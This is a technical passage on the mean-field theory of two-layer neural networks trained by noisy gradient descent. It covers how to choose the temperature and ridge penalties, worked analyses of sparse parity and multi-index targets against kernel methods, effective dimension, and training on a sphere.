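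- the network's output is continuous and piecewise linear, with kinks along at most 2P − 1 hyperplanes;
- the vectors (w, b) lie on at most 2P − 1 rays from the origin, so a network with 2P − 1 neurons could compute the same function;
- no two rays produce the same pattern of active, inactive and borderline training inputs, and every ray activates at least one of them.

They call this effective width collapse. The theorem concerns the minimiser, which noisy training reaches when the width goes to infinity before the training time does. It also requires the ridge penalty to tend to a positive limit. Since ReLU is unbounded, the proof uses a smoothed neuron with capped output, and the cap has to grow exponentially in 1/λ. The result covers any limit of the minimisers as λ falls, but whether they converge to a single limit is an open question. The statement about rays also assumes convergence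 in Wasserstein distance. For general d, the theorem does not indicate how small λ must be.

The number of rays is finite but often large. For inputs in general position, P is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n − 1, i) for i from 0 to d. There can be up to 73 rays for nine points in the plane, 19,999 for 10,000 points on a line, and about 100 million for 10,000 points in the plane.

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar say the width bound is too weak to control test error because it grows with n. They suggest instead using their bound on the learned function's slope, which is 2(d + 2) + 2·(average of y²)/r for the full squared error. With d = 2, an average y² of 1 and r = 0.01, the slope is at most 208. Bounds that rely only on a function's slope fall like n^(−1/d) when d is above 2, so this approach works only in low dimensions.

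One simulation trained 1,000 neurons on nine points in the plane with weight decay and no added noise. After two million steps, the weight vectors had formed clusters less than 0.05 degrees wide. Larger weight decay gave flatter functions, and more noise gave smoother ones. The change can be abrupt. Shang and colleagues prove a sharp transition near λ = 1 in index models, where the target depends on a few directions of the input.

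### Experiments with and without entropy

The most direct tests of the entropy penalty are still the small experiments in *Particle Dual Averaging*. The one-dimensional curve fit described earlier used r = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001. The test-error comparison used 500 examples with 50 inputs each and 500 neurons. In the version described earlier, the target was a linear function, and entropy helped once the labels were noisy enough. With a target made of several neurons with step activations, entropy helped at every noise level, including zero, and the advantage grew with the noise. A network with the kernel scaling did considerably worse than the mean-field network, with or without entropy.

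These experiments compare one entropy strength with none, so they do not locate the best λ. Their values of λ are also far below those in the theory. For 500 examples, 1/√n is 0.045, about 90 times the λ of 0.0005 used in the experiment. The log-Sobolev bound would give no useful guarantee of convergence at such a small λ, yet the networks trained to convergence.

The comparison changes the algorithm as well as the penalty. In another of the paper's experiments, with equal penalties, particle dual averaging with early stopping had slightly lower test error than ordinary noisy gradient descent. Part of the advantage over stochastic gradient descent may therefore come from the algorithm. According to the paper, early stopping or another explicit penalty can also limit overfitting.

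In *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) sampled the weights of fully connected three-layer ReLU networks at a range of temperatures, using a method that scales to more than a million weights. The networks classified noisy copies of random reference vectors. Intermediate temperatures gave the lowest test error, about the same as stochastic gradient descent, without early stopping or a validation set. This fits the predicted balance of bias and gap, although the networks have an extra layer and the data are synthetic. It is a reason to search for λ instead of taking the smallest value at which the network trains.

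### A procedure for choosing λ and r

1. Find the largest output R of a neuron and the steepest slope q of the loss. The constants are then B = qR and c = 2q²R².
2. Choose the prior's standard deviation s without looking at the training data. Aim for the typical size of a weight in a network that solves the task, and err on the wide side. Draw the initial weights from this prior.
3. Start with a λ large enough for fast training, such as B, and set r = λ/(2s²).
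4. Train until the objective is flat, then divide λ and r by 3 and continue from the current weights. This is a coarse form of annealing.
5. Record the loss on held-out data at each stage. Continue down to about 1/√n, and further if the held-out loss is still falling. Keep the λ with the lowest held-out loss.
6. Repeat with s halved and doubled if the signs in the table below point that way.

Trying several settings of λ and s weakens the guarantee only slightly. The complexity bound assumes a prior that does not depend on the data, but it can hold for 20 pairs at once if each is given a twentieth of the failure probability. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this raises the confidence term from 0.015 to 0.019.

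The larger problem is that the bound is weak. For the logistic loss with |h| ≤ 1 and K unknown, the bound on the average gap is 0.075 at λ = 0.1, 0.24 at λ = 0.01 and 0.42 at λ = 0.003. A held-out set usually gives a stronger guarantee. With 2,000 held-out examples, all 20 measured misclassification rates are within 0.046 of the true rates with 99% confidence.

A useful diagnostic is the ratio of the neurons' average squared length after training to its value under the prior, Dλ/2r. If the ratio is close to 1, the data have probably had little effect. In the problem with two training points, the ratio is 1.7 at λ = 0.02 and about 100 at λ = 0.0002, both with r = 0.01.

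| Setting | Signs that it is too large | Signs that it is too small |
|---|---|---|
| λ, with r changing in proportion | The diagnostic is close to 1. Training and held-out losses agree, and both are near the loss of a network that outputs zero. | The held-out loss is well above the training loss. Repeated runs end at clearly different losses, or the estimated duality gap stays large. |
| r, with λ fixed | The weights are small and the training loss is high. Lowering λ and r together does not help much, but lowering r alone does. | Most tanh neurons return values near ±1 for every input, and training is slow. Raising r alone lowers the held-out loss. |

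## Worked example: sparse parity

Sparse parity is the classification task on which mean-field theory gives the clearest advantage over kernel methods. Each of the d coordinates of an input x equals 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every input has length 1. The label y is the sign of the product of a small number k of these coordinates. The learner does not know which k coordinates are relevant, but the formulas below number them from 1 to k.

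For k = 2 this is the XOR problem:

| Sign of x₁ | Sign of x₂ | Number positive, p | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 2 | +1 |
| + | − | 1 | −1 |
| − | + | 1 | −1 |
| − | − | 0 | +1 |

Given x₁ alone, both labels are equally likely, and the same is true given x₂ alone. For general k, any k − 1 of the relevant coordinates are independent of the label, so a learner cannot find the relevant coordinates one at a time by looking for correlations with the label.

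### Why kernel methods need about dᵏ examples

A kernel method returns a weighted sum of the functions K(x, xᵢ), one for each of the n training inputs xᵢ. This sum therefore lies in a space of at most n dimensions, which depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

Each choice of k coordinates gives one possible target, and any two targets are uncorrelated. An n-dimensional space can therefore capture, on average over the targets, at most a share n/C(d, k) of their variance, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k coordinates out of d. With d = 100 there are 4,950 targets for k = 2 and 161,700 for k = 3. With 1,000 examples, the mean squared error is then at least 0.80 for the average pair and 0.99 for the average triple, compared with 1 for a predictor that always returns zero. If a kernel treats all coordinates alike, it does equally well on every target, so the bound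 holds for each one.

A predictor with a large squared error may still get the signs right, so classification needs a separate proof. *Improved Statistical and Computational Complexity of the Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Oko and colleagues, 2024) gives one for rotationally invariant kernels. If n is at most of order d^(k−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, and d is large enough, then with probability at least 0.99 the predictor misclassifies a constant fraction of new inputs, whatever the weights in the sum. This result covers networks in the lazy regime.

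### Neurons that compute a parity

When neurons can move, the features depend on the labels. To turn this into a guarantee, Suzuki and colleagues first constructed a distribution of neurons that solves the task at a moderate KL divergence from the prior. Their neuron has weights θ = (w, b₁, b₂):

h(θ, x) = R · [tanh(w·x + b₁) + 2 tanh(b₂)]/3

It is smooth and never exceeds R in size, so the theorems for bounded neurons apply.

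The label depends only on p, the number of positive relevant coordinates. The construction goes as follows:

1. Set the k relevant weights to L√d and the others to zero. Then w·x = L(2p − k).
2. Choose b₁ so that the first tanh switches from −1 to 1 as p goes from i − 1 to i, and choose b₂ so that 2 tanh(b₂) = 1. The neuron returns about 0 when p < i and about 2R/3 when p ≥ i.
3. Add a second group of neurons that returns about −2R/3 when p ≥ i + 1 and 0 otherwise. Together the two groups make a bump at p = i.
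4. Make one bump for every i from 0 to k, with alternating signs.

The 2(k + 1) groups have equal shares of the neurons, so the output is about ±R/(3(k + 1)). Suzuki and colleagues set R = k, which keeps the margin from shrinking as k grows.

Each group is a Gaussian centred on its point, which keeps the KL divergence finite. Its variance in w and b₁ is s², the same as the prior's. Because every input has length 1, this adds noise of variance 2s² to w·x + b₁ for any d. An L of order log k is enough to overcome this noise.

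Shifting a Gaussian by a vector v gives a KL divergence of |v|²/(2s²) from the original. Here the relevant weights contribute L²kd/(2s²) and the biases a term of order L²k². The KL divergence K of the whole mixture is no more than the average over its groups, so K is of order k(log k)²d. The factor d arises because each coordinate is 1/√d in size, so a neuron responds to it only if the corresponding weight is of order √d.

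For k = 2, take R = 2, s = 1 and L = 3. The output is then about 0.20 when the label is +1 and −0.19 when it is −1. The logistic loss is 0.601, compared with 0.693 for a network that always returns zero. The KL divergence is about 9d + 17, or 917 for d = 100.

### From the construction to the test error

The penalty λK must be smaller than the construction's reduction in loss. Setting the penalty to half that reduction gives λ = 0.092/(2 × 917) = 0.00005 for d = 100, and in general a λ of order 1/(k(log k)²d). With this λ, the minimiser μ* of the population objective has a test loss of at most 0.647, which is below log 2.

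Together with the symmetry of the task, an average loss below log 2 implies that μ* classifies every input correctly. Flipping an irrelevant coordinate in every input and the matching weight in every neuron leaves the objective unchanged. Since the minimiser is unique, its output cannot depend on that coordinate. Flipping a relevant coordinate reverses every label. If we also flip the matching weight and then negate all the weights of each neuron, the outputs reverse too, because h is odd in θ, and the objective is again unchanged. So y·f(x) has the same value at every input, and this value is positive because the average loss is below log 2. In the example the margin is at least 0.09.

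The localisation argument then carries the result from μ* to the network trained on n examples. Up to a confidence term and a log log n factor, Suzuki and colleagues state the misclassification rate as at most of order

k²(log k)²d/n

Their general theorem gives a bound of order R²/(λn). Substituting R = k and the chosen λ gives k³ instead of k², which does not change the dependence on d.

Once n is of order k⁶(log k)⁴d², the trained network classifies every input correctly, and the probability of failure falls exponentially in n/(k⁶(log k)⁴d²). For k = 2, this threshold grows no more slowly with d than the number of examples a kernel method needs, so the advantage over kernel methods comes from the d/n bound. For k ≥ 3 and large d, both results need fewer than dᵏ examples.

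The constants are much less favourable than the rates. In the example with d = 100, the earlier localisation calculation bounds the misclassification rate by about 1.5 × 10⁸/n, ignoring logarithmic and confidence terms. Guaranteeing 10% error would therefore take about 1.5 billion examples, and raising R to 15 would reduce this only about threefold.

### Comparison with other methods for k = 2

Ji and Telgarsky (2019) analysed stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in the kernel regime. Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, reduced the width their analysis required from d⁸ to d². Telgarsky also proved a d/ε result for training in which the hidden weights can change length but not direction. This requires an enormously wide network because some neurons must point in useful directions from the start.

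Wei and co-authors (2019) reached a sample complexity of d/ε with noisy training of an infinitely wide network. Barak and co-authors (2022) used one large gradient step to find the relevant coordinates and then trained only the output layer. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network learns XOR when both layers are trained with ordinary minibatch SGD.

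The table gives the orders of growth for a misclassification rate of ε, leaving out logarithmic factors except in the last row.

| Work | Method | Examples | Width | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | SGD, kernel regime | d²/ε | d⁸ | d²/ε |
| Telgarsky | SGD | d²/ε | d² | d²/ε |
| Barak and co-authors | One large step, then output layer | d³/ε² | Constant | d/ε² |
| Wei and co-authors | Noisy gradient flow | d/ε | Infinite | Infinite time |
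| Telgarsky | Gradient flow, fixed directions | d/ε | dᵈ | Infinite time |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Noisy gradient descent | d/ε | Exponential in d | Exponential in d |
| Glasgow | Minibatch SGD, both layers | d · polylog(d), for a test loss that vanishes as d grows | polylog(d) or more | polylog(d) |

Only the results of Suzuki and colleagues and Barak and co-authors also cover larger k.

Glasgow's proof shows why a network can learn XOR quickly without added noise. While the network's output is small, the neurons evolve almost independently, and the useful part of the weights grows exponentially in many of them. After a time of order log d, these neurons dominate the output. The result does not use an entropy penalty. Its proof does not use the mean-field limit either, which Glasgow notes is a valid approximation only for a constant time in this setting.

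Glasgow also shows that a sample size proportional to d is close to the best possible for rotationally invariant training. A method that uses the coordinates directly can succeed with fewer examples. For k = 2 and d = 100, a computer could check all 4,950 pairs of coordinates against 30 examples, and the probability that any wrong pair fits them all is about 5 in a million.

### The experiment

Suzuki and colleagues trained networks of 2,000 neurons on the XOR problem, with d from 5 to 150 and n from 50 to 2,000. They used R = 15, λ = 0.1/d, a prior of variance 5 and 10,000 steps of size 0.2, and averaged the test accuracy over five trials.

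Accuracy rose above 50% along a boundary where n grew almost in proportion to d, and was nearly perfect above a curve where n grew like d². These two boundaries match the two theorems. The experiment did not include a kernel method, but by the counting argument, a kernel method at d = 150 and n = 2,000 can capture at most 18% of the variance on average across targets.

Over ten runs with k = 3, accuracy was about 70% along a line n ∝ d and about 90% along a curve n ∝ d². For k = 4, with much smaller d, only the linear boundary appeared, again at about 70%. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the constants and the number of steps may grow exponentially with k.

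The amount of noise also matters. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports an experiment on sparse parity that varied both the noise and the number of examples. Test error fell sharply at a certain number of examples, and a moderate amount of noise reduced that number.

### Exponential bounds and 2,000 neurons

At d = 100 the XOR experiment had λ = 0.001 and R = 15. The log-Sobolev bound contains the factor exp(−2R/λ) = exp(−30,000), so the guaranteed training time is of order e³⁰⁰⁰⁰. The actual training time was 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000. Suzuki and colleagues lower λ in stages in their parity theorem, but the exponent is still of the same order, k²(log k)²d.

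The exponential width in their theorem is easier to remove. The later width bounds do not contain 1/α, and they limit the squared output error after long training to at most order R⁴/(λm). A width of order d is therefore enough for fixed k and a fixed error rate. The constants are still large. In the example with d = 100 and R = 2, keeping the width's contribution to the misclassification rate below 10% would take about 180 million neurons.

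The experiment shows that the theoretical width and time are far from necessary for XOR with up to 150 inputs. Suzuki and colleagues used one width and one number of steps, so it does not show how the required width and number of steps grow with d. It also does not confirm that noisy training reached the theorem's minimiser. At d = 100, a weight that the data do not affect starts with variance 1 and should end with variance 5, but after a training time of 2,000 its variance is only 3.2, so the networks that classified well had probably not finished converging.

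The guaranteed time is also worse than that of exhaustive search, which takes about dᵏ checks per example, a polynomial in d for fixed k. The theorem is therefore evidence about how many examples noisy gradient descent needs, but not about whether it learns parities efficiently.

### Inputs with unequal variances

Real inputs rarely have the same variance in every direction. Nitanda and colleagues let coordinate j take the values ±σⱼ, with the squares σⱼ² adding up to 1. To respond to a relevant coordinate, a neuron now needs a weight of L/σⱼ, so the KL divergence of the construction is of order

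(log k)² · Σⱼ 1/σⱼ²

where the sum runs over the k relevant coordinates. When all variances equal 1/d, the sum is kd, as before. If two relevant coordinates out of 100 each carry a quarter of the total variance, the sum falls from 200 to 8. With L = 3 and s = 1, K falls from 917 to about 53, which allows a λ 17 times as large.

If every relevant coordinate has a variance of at least order 1/k, then K does not depend on d. The number of examples needed no longer grows with d, apart from logarithmic factors, and the required time and width become polynomial in d. The constants can still be impractical. In the example with two strong coordinates, the exponent 2R/λ in the log-Sobolev bound falls from 80,000 to only about 4,600.

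The experiment used k = 3, d = 300 and 2,000 neurons, with the relevant coordinates κ times as large as the others. The theory bounds the error by a constant times d/(κ²n), so doubling κ should cut the number of examples needed to a quarter. The boundary between low and high accuracy followed the predicted line. The benefit depends on the large directions being the relevant ones. If they are irrelevant, the relevant σⱼ are smaller and K rises.

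### Lowering the computing cost

The gradient can reveal the relevant coordinates when they do not stand out in the inputs. At the start of training the network outputs zero, and the expected gradient for a weight on coordinate j depends on the average of y·xⱼ times a function of w·x. The product y·xⱼ contains k − 1 coordinates if j is relevant, because xⱼ cancels, and k + 1 if j is irrelevant, in which case the average is smaller. Nitanda and colleagues compute this gradient for many random neurons and use its covariance matrix to rescale the inputs, which enlarges the relevant coordinates, before running noisy gradient descent.

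After this step K no longer depends on d, even for inputs with equal variances, so neither the width nor the training time grows exponentially with d. But the gradient signal is so weak that estimating it takes about d^(k+1) examples, which is a million for k = 2 and d = 100. This is d times the lower bound for kernels, although Nitanda and colleagues believe the extra factor comes from their proof. The trained network is still smaller than a kernel predictor, which has to store about dᵏ training examples.

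Other gradient methods need fewer examples than this. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) studies SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), this method learns a k-parity in about log d steps, using batches of about d^(k−1) examples. The same paper describes a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of bounded size, with rotationally invariant starting weights, need at least on the order of d^(k−1) online steps when k ≥ 2. Online training uses fresh examples at every step, so the conjecture does not directly limit noisy gradient descent that reuses its n examples.

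For noisy gradient descent itself, the computation in Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' analysis may still be exponential in an effective dimension, and they say that removing this dependence requires further assumptions. *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) instead addresses the computation in each step. Reducing it would make wide networks more practical, but the guarantee for equal-variance parity would still require exponentially many steps.

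## Worked example: targets that depend on a few directions

A parity depends on a few coordinates of the input, but many other targets depend on a few directions that need not line up with the coordinates. In a single-index model, the label is y = g(u·x) plus noise, where u is an unknown unit vector and the link function g takes one number. In a multi-index model, the label is y = g(u₁·x, …, u_M·x) plus noise, with M much smaller than the input dimension d.

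The product x₁x₂ is an example with M = 2. It is also a difference of two single-index functions:

x₁x₂ = ½(u₁·x)² − ½(u₂·x)²

where u₁ = (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2 and u₂ = (1, −1, 0, …, 0)/√2. A learner that knew u₁ and u₂ would face a problem with two inputs, however large d is.

### Why d examples can suffice and gradient descent often needs more

Specifying M directions in d dimensions takes M·d numbers, so for fixed M, on the order of d examples should be enough. A brute-force search shows this for one direction and a known link. A list of 21ᵈ candidate directions can be chosen so that every direction lies within 0.1 of one of them. The learner computes each candidate's average loss on n examples and keeps the candidate with the lowest. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with 99% confidence all the measured losses are within √(log(200 · 21ᵈ)/(2n)) of the expected losses. For d = 100 and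 n = 10,000 this bound is 0.12 for any link, but the search would have to evaluate about 10¹³² candidates.

Gradient descent follows a slope instead, and at the start of training that slope can be tiny. Suppose that the inputs are standard Gaussian and a neuron is σ(w·x) with |w| = 1. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian. Expanding σ and g in them shows how well the neuron matches the target:

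average of σ(w·x)·g(u·x) = b₀c₀ + b₁c₁t + b₂c₂t²/2! + b₃c₃t³/3! + …

Here t = w·u is the cosine between the neuron and the hidden direction, bⱼ is the average of σ times the j-th polynomial, and cⱼ is the same average with g in place of σ. The information exponent s of the link g is the smallest j ≥ 1 with cⱼ ≠ 0, so s = 3 for g(z) = z³ − 3z.

A random direction has t of about 1/√d, and the slope of the match is proportional to t^(s−1). With d = 10,000, this factor is 0.01 for s = 2, 10⁻⁴ for s = 3 and 10⁻⁶ for s = 4. If t grows at the rate t^(s−1) and s is above 2, t takes a time of order d^(s/2−1) to become large, which is 100 for s = 3 and 10,000 for s = 4. Sampling noise hides such a weak slope unless n is large, so analyses of gradient descent typically require a number of examples equal to d raised to a power that grows with s, as Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues explain. Kernel methods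 with random features have a similar problem. According to Shang and colleagues, the squared error of these methods is at least the noise variance times dˢ/n, so for s = 3 and d = 100 it is at least the noise variance even with a million examples.

When training reuses examples or changes the loss, a smaller number, the generative exponent, takes the place of s. For polynomial links it is at most 2, and some variants of stochastic gradient descent learn these targets from nearly d examples in polynomial time. When the generative exponent is larger than 2, a known lower bound shows that statistical query methods, which use the data only through noisy averages, need exponential time with about d examples.

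### The effective dimension

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that noisy gradient descent with weight decay can learn any multi-index target with a suitably smooth link from nearly the minimum number of examples. Neither exponent affects the rate. What matters is the effective dimension:

d_eff = (total variance of the inputs) / (average variance along the hidden directions)

When every direction has the same variance, d_eff equals d. The table gives four cases with 1,000 inputs and one hidden direction u. In the last three, one direction has variance 1,001 and the others have variance 1.

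| Inputs | Total variance | Variance along u | d_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Large direction is u | 2,000 | 1,001 | 2 |
| Large direction has cosine 0.1 with u | 2,000 | 11 | 182 |
| Large direction is random (cosine about 0.03) | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 |

Statisticians estimating a covariance matrix use a different effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest variance, which is 2 in each of the last three rows. For learning a target, a high-variance direction helps only if it points partly along u. If the i-th largest variance and the target's alignment with the corresponding direction both fall at least as fast as 1/i, d_eff grows no faster than a power of log d.

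A rough calculation shows where d_eff comes from. Let T be the total variance and v the average variance along the hidden directions. To respond to the hidden directions, a neuron needs weights of length about 1/√v. Spreading the neurons with the prior's standard deviation s adds a random amount of size s√T to w·x, and keeping this below ε requires s = ε/√T. Shifting the prior by 1/√v then costs a KL divergence of

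K = 1/(2s²v) = d_eff/(2ε²)

By the complexity lemma, this K gives a sample size proportional to d_eff. The temperature λ has to be about ε/K, so the log-Sobolev bound on training time is exponential in d_eff. With every constant set to 1 and ε = 0.5, an effective dimension of 2 gives λ = 0.125 and a factor of e¹⁶, or about 9 million, in the training-time bound. An effective dimension of 100 gives λ = 0.0025 and a factor of e⁸⁰⁰.

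The theorem has the same form. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs d_eff examples, and both the width and the number of steps are d times an exponential in d_eff. The test loss then tends to the lowest value the noise allows, but the theorem gives no rate. As with parity, later width bounds should remove the exponential from the width.

The inputs can have any covariance and need only sub-Gaussian tails. Each neuron is the difference of two smoothed, capped ReLUs with fixed output weights, so the network can produce negative outputs. A finite noisy network occasionally has a very large error, so the loss must have a bounded slope, which excludes the squared loss.

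The condition on the link limits its slope to at most order 1/√v, so a hidden direction with much less variance than the others can hardly affect the target. A parity that includes a low-variance coordinate violates this condition, which is why the parity bound, the sum of 1/σⱼ² over the relevant coordinates, is larger than d_eff. When two relevant coordinates each have a quarter of the variance, the parity bound is 8 and d_eff is 4.

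An earlier guarantee by Bach for M directions required d^((M+3)/2) examples, or 100,000 for M = 2 and d = 100, and did not quantify the computation. Methods that fix a grid of hidden weights and train only the output layer need computation exponential in d, even when d_eff is small, unless the user builds the covariance into the grid. Noisy gradient descent adapts without being given the covariance.

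### Confining the weights to a sphere

The exponential time comes from valleys in the landscape of a single neuron. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that a curved weight space can remove them. Suppose that every weight vector must have length 1. Noise alone then spreads the neurons evenly over the sphere, so no ridge penalty is needed and the uniform distribution serves as the prior. In high dimensions the sphere's curvature acts like a strong pull towards a single valley. If the loss has slope at most 1, the log-Sobolev constant of every Gibbs distribution satisfies

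α ≥ d − 2 − q/λ

where q is an upper limit on the curvature of a neuron's output in its weights, averaged over the data. With d = 1,000, q = 1 and λ = 0.002, α is at least 498. The bound for bounded neurons in flat space contains the factor exp(−1,000) at this temperature.

The formula is useful only if λ is above q/d. The bias λK must also be small, so some distribution that fits the data must have a KL divergence K from the uniform distribution that is much smaller than d. The training time is then of order K/(εd), up to a logarithmic factor, and falls as d grows. The number of examples is of order K/ε², with further terms that depend on the covariance and on 1/ε⁴. The theorem applies to an infinitely wide network trained in continuous time. The authors expect the computation needed with finite steps and finite width to be polynomial.

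Targets whose neurons point in all directions meet the condition on K. If the target's neurons are at most 20 times as dense in one place as in another, K is at most log 20 ≈ 3. Targets with a few hidden directions don't meet it, because only a tiny part of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any one direction. Gathering the neurons within 60° of u requires a KL divergence of about 0.14d, and within 30° about 0.69d. At the lowest temperature that the formula allows, the bias is then about 0.14q or 0.69q, and increasing d does not reduce it. It is an open question whether training on a sphere can take polynomial time for a fixed number of hidden directions.

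### Neurons gather near the hidden directions

Shang and colleagues also put the weights on a sphere, but they ask where the neurons end up. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the loss is the squared error, and each neuron is σ(w·x) with an output weight of 1. The target is a smaller network with the same σ:

f*(x) = a₁σ(u₁·x) + … + a_Mσ(u_M·x)

where the shares aⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Entropy is the only penalty, and it favours neurons spread evenly over the sphere.

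A linear neuron, σ(z) = z, shows the competition between the loss and the entropy. It is unbounded, so the theorems do not cover it, but for one hidden direction and unlimited data the minimiser has an exact form. The network's output depends only on the average weight vector, which points along u and has some length c. The Gibbs condition gives a density proportional to exp(κ w·u) with κ = 2(1 − c)/λ. In three dimensions c = coth κ − 1/κ, and solving the two equations gives:

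| λ | Average cosine with u | Neurons within 60° of u | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 29% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 50% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 89% | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 99.9% | 0.0050 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.0005 |

If the neurons were spread uniformly, 25% of them would lie within 60° of u. As λ falls, the entropy penalty still favours spreading, but gathering neurons near u lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

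Shang and colleagues proved that this happens for general smooth, bounded σ and finite data. When λ tends to zero, the neurons gather around the hidden directions, and the share of neurons nearest to each uⱼ approaches its weight aⱼ. When λ tends to infinity, the neurons do not concentrate on any small part of the sphere. The bound L(ν)/λ on the KL divergence, with ν uniform, also shows this for large λ. If L(ν) = 1 and λ = 100, a region with 1% of the sphere's area can hold at most 8% of the neurons.

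They describe this as a sharp transition at λ ≈ 1. The proofs compare very small λ with very large λ, so they give the scale of the change but not a critical value. The gathering theorem also requires λd to be below a constant. In the three-dimensional example, the change happens gradually over about a hundredfold range of λ.

The Hermite expansion shows why a small error forces the neurons to gather. For one hidden direction, with s now the information exponent of σ,

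squared error ≥ (b_s²/s!) · (1 − average of (w·u)ˢ)²

If b_s²/s! is 0.25 and the squared error is 0.0001, the average of (w·u)ˢ is at least 0.98. Almost all neurons must then point along u if s is odd, or along either u or −u if s is even. If σ is an even function, neurons pointing along u and −u compute the same function, and since the minimiser is unique, exactly half of the neurons point each way. Otherwise a later odd term in the expansion penalises the group at −u.

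### Error rates and their limits

For one hidden direction, Shang and colleagues bound the squared distance between the trained network and f*. With probability at least 1 − δ it is at most a constant times

(d·log(C₀dn) + log(4/δ))/n + λd·(2 + log(1/(λd)))

The first term is the error from estimating d numbers from n examples. The second is the bias from the entropy penalty. Concentrating the neurons within a distance ρ of u requires a KL divergence of about d·log(1/ρ), and leaving them at distance ρ adds an error of order ρ². The best ρ² is of order λd.

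With d = 10, n = 100,000 and all constants equal to 1, the first term is 0.0014. The second is 0.066 at λ = 0.001 and 0.0011 at λ = 1/n. λ must therefore be about 1/n or less to reach the rate d/n, up to logarithms. For M directions the rate is Md/n. The information exponent affects only the constant, in contrast to the factor dˢ for random features.

Such a small λ does not lead to overfitting, because the network's output is an average of values of σ and so stays within σ's range. If noise puts each label outside that range with probability 1%, the probability that some network of this kind can fit 1,000 labels exactly is at most 0.004%. The statistical bound holds even at λ = 0, but it is not known whether training without noise reaches the minimiser.

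Several conditions limit the result:

- The theory keeps d fixed while n grows, so it does not describe training sets whose size is comparable to a large d.
- The constants worsen quickly with M and when two hidden directions are close together. A third theorem has constants that do not depend on M, but it needs nearly perpendicular directions.
- The guaranteed training time is of order exp(Cn), because the log-Sobolev bound contains exp(−C/λ).
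- The network must use the same σ as the target, so the link is well specified.

The last condition is essential. Shang and colleagues give a counterexample with the target sin(ωu·x) for a large ω. Their networks have no biases, output weights of size at most A, and hidden weights of length at most W. Averaged over the other directions, such a network's output changes along u at a rate of at most A·W times the steepest slope of σ. If this limit is 1 and ω is 51, the output cannot follow the oscillations. Because of the limits on the weights, and not because of training, the squared error then stays near 0.5 however many training examples there are, which is about as large as for a network that always returns zero.

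### Choosing among kernels

A network with trainable output weights can handle more links. In *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, the output weights solve a ridge regression exactly, so each distribution μ of hidden weights defines one kernel. The paper studies the union of the kernel spaces whose μ has a KL divergence of at most K from the prior, with a limit on the size of the output weights. Training can use the labels to select μ, whereas a kernel method uses one space fixed beforehand.

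For labels without noise, the squared error of the minimiser is at most of order √(K/n), so the number of examples needed is proportional to K. This requires λ to be of order 1/√(Kn), which makes the bias λK the same size as the error. (The theorem as printed has λ = 1/√n, which would make the bias K/√n.)

The paper also shows that no single kernel does as well. Let the inputs be uniform on {−1, 1}ᵈ, the neurons be tanh(w·x + b), and K be of order d log d. For any fixed power p and any n functions, with n at most half of C(d, p), some target in the union is at least 1/4 away, in root mean square, from every weighted sum of those functions. With d = 100 and p = 3, a kernel method given 80,850 examples therefore still has an error of at least 1/4 on some target. The network needs a constant times d log d examples, where d log d is about 461 and the constant depends on p.

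The upper bound on K comes from an explicit network for a target g(u·x) with |g′| ≤ 1:

1. Centre the hidden weights at τu and squeeze them to a small standard deviation, so that every neuron responds almost only to u·x.
2. Spread the biases evenly, so that the neurons switch from −1 to 1 at evenly spaced values of u·x.
3. Make each output weight proportional to the slope of g at the value where the neuron switches.

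The sum of these steps reproduces g up to a constant, with an error of about 1/(2τ) because each step is gradual. For d = 100, τ = 5, |u·x| ≤ 3 and a hidden standard deviation of 1/300, the KL divergence from a standard normal prior is about 570. Most of this comes from narrowing the distribution of the hidden weights, which is why K grows like d log d.

Training finds such an arrangement for a single-index target with Gaussian inputs. If n is at least of order d log d and λ is of order 1/(d log d), the neurons' average squared cosine with u rises from 1/d at the start to a constant that does not shrink with d. The link function must be bounded and have a bounded slope, but it can have any information exponent.

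### Why added label noise can help

Noisy labels distort the choice of kernel. Let c be the ridge strength on the output weights and K_μ the n × n kernel matrix. The degrees of freedom of the kernel measure how many independent patterns it can fit:

df(μ) = sum over the eigenvalues e of K_μ of e/(e + nc)

With nc = 1, an eigenvalue of 9 contributes 0.9 to the degrees of freedom df(μ), and one of 0.1 contributes 0.09. If the labels contain noise of variance v, the noise adds v·(1 − df(μ)/n) to the reduced objective on average. This pushes training towards kernels with more degrees of freedom, since they fit the noise better.

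The paper's remedy is to add fresh random noise of variance τ² to the labels at every step before solving for the output weights, then use the original labels to update the hidden weights. Output weights that have fitted the fresh noise do worse on the original labels, which on average adds exactly τ²·df(μ)/n to the objective. Setting τ² = v cancels the distortion, while τ² = 2v leaves a penalty of v·df(μ)/n, the size that balances bias against variance.

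The guarantee applies only when the penalised objective is still convex. That objective equals τ² plus c times the trace of (K_μ + ncI)⁻¹(yyᵀ − τ²I), which is convex in μ if yyᵀ − τ²I has no negative eigenvalue. For a single output, yyᵀ has rank one, so this condition fails for every positive τ². The theorem therefore requires at least n related tasks that share the hidden layer, so that the average of yyᵀ over tasks can have full rank.

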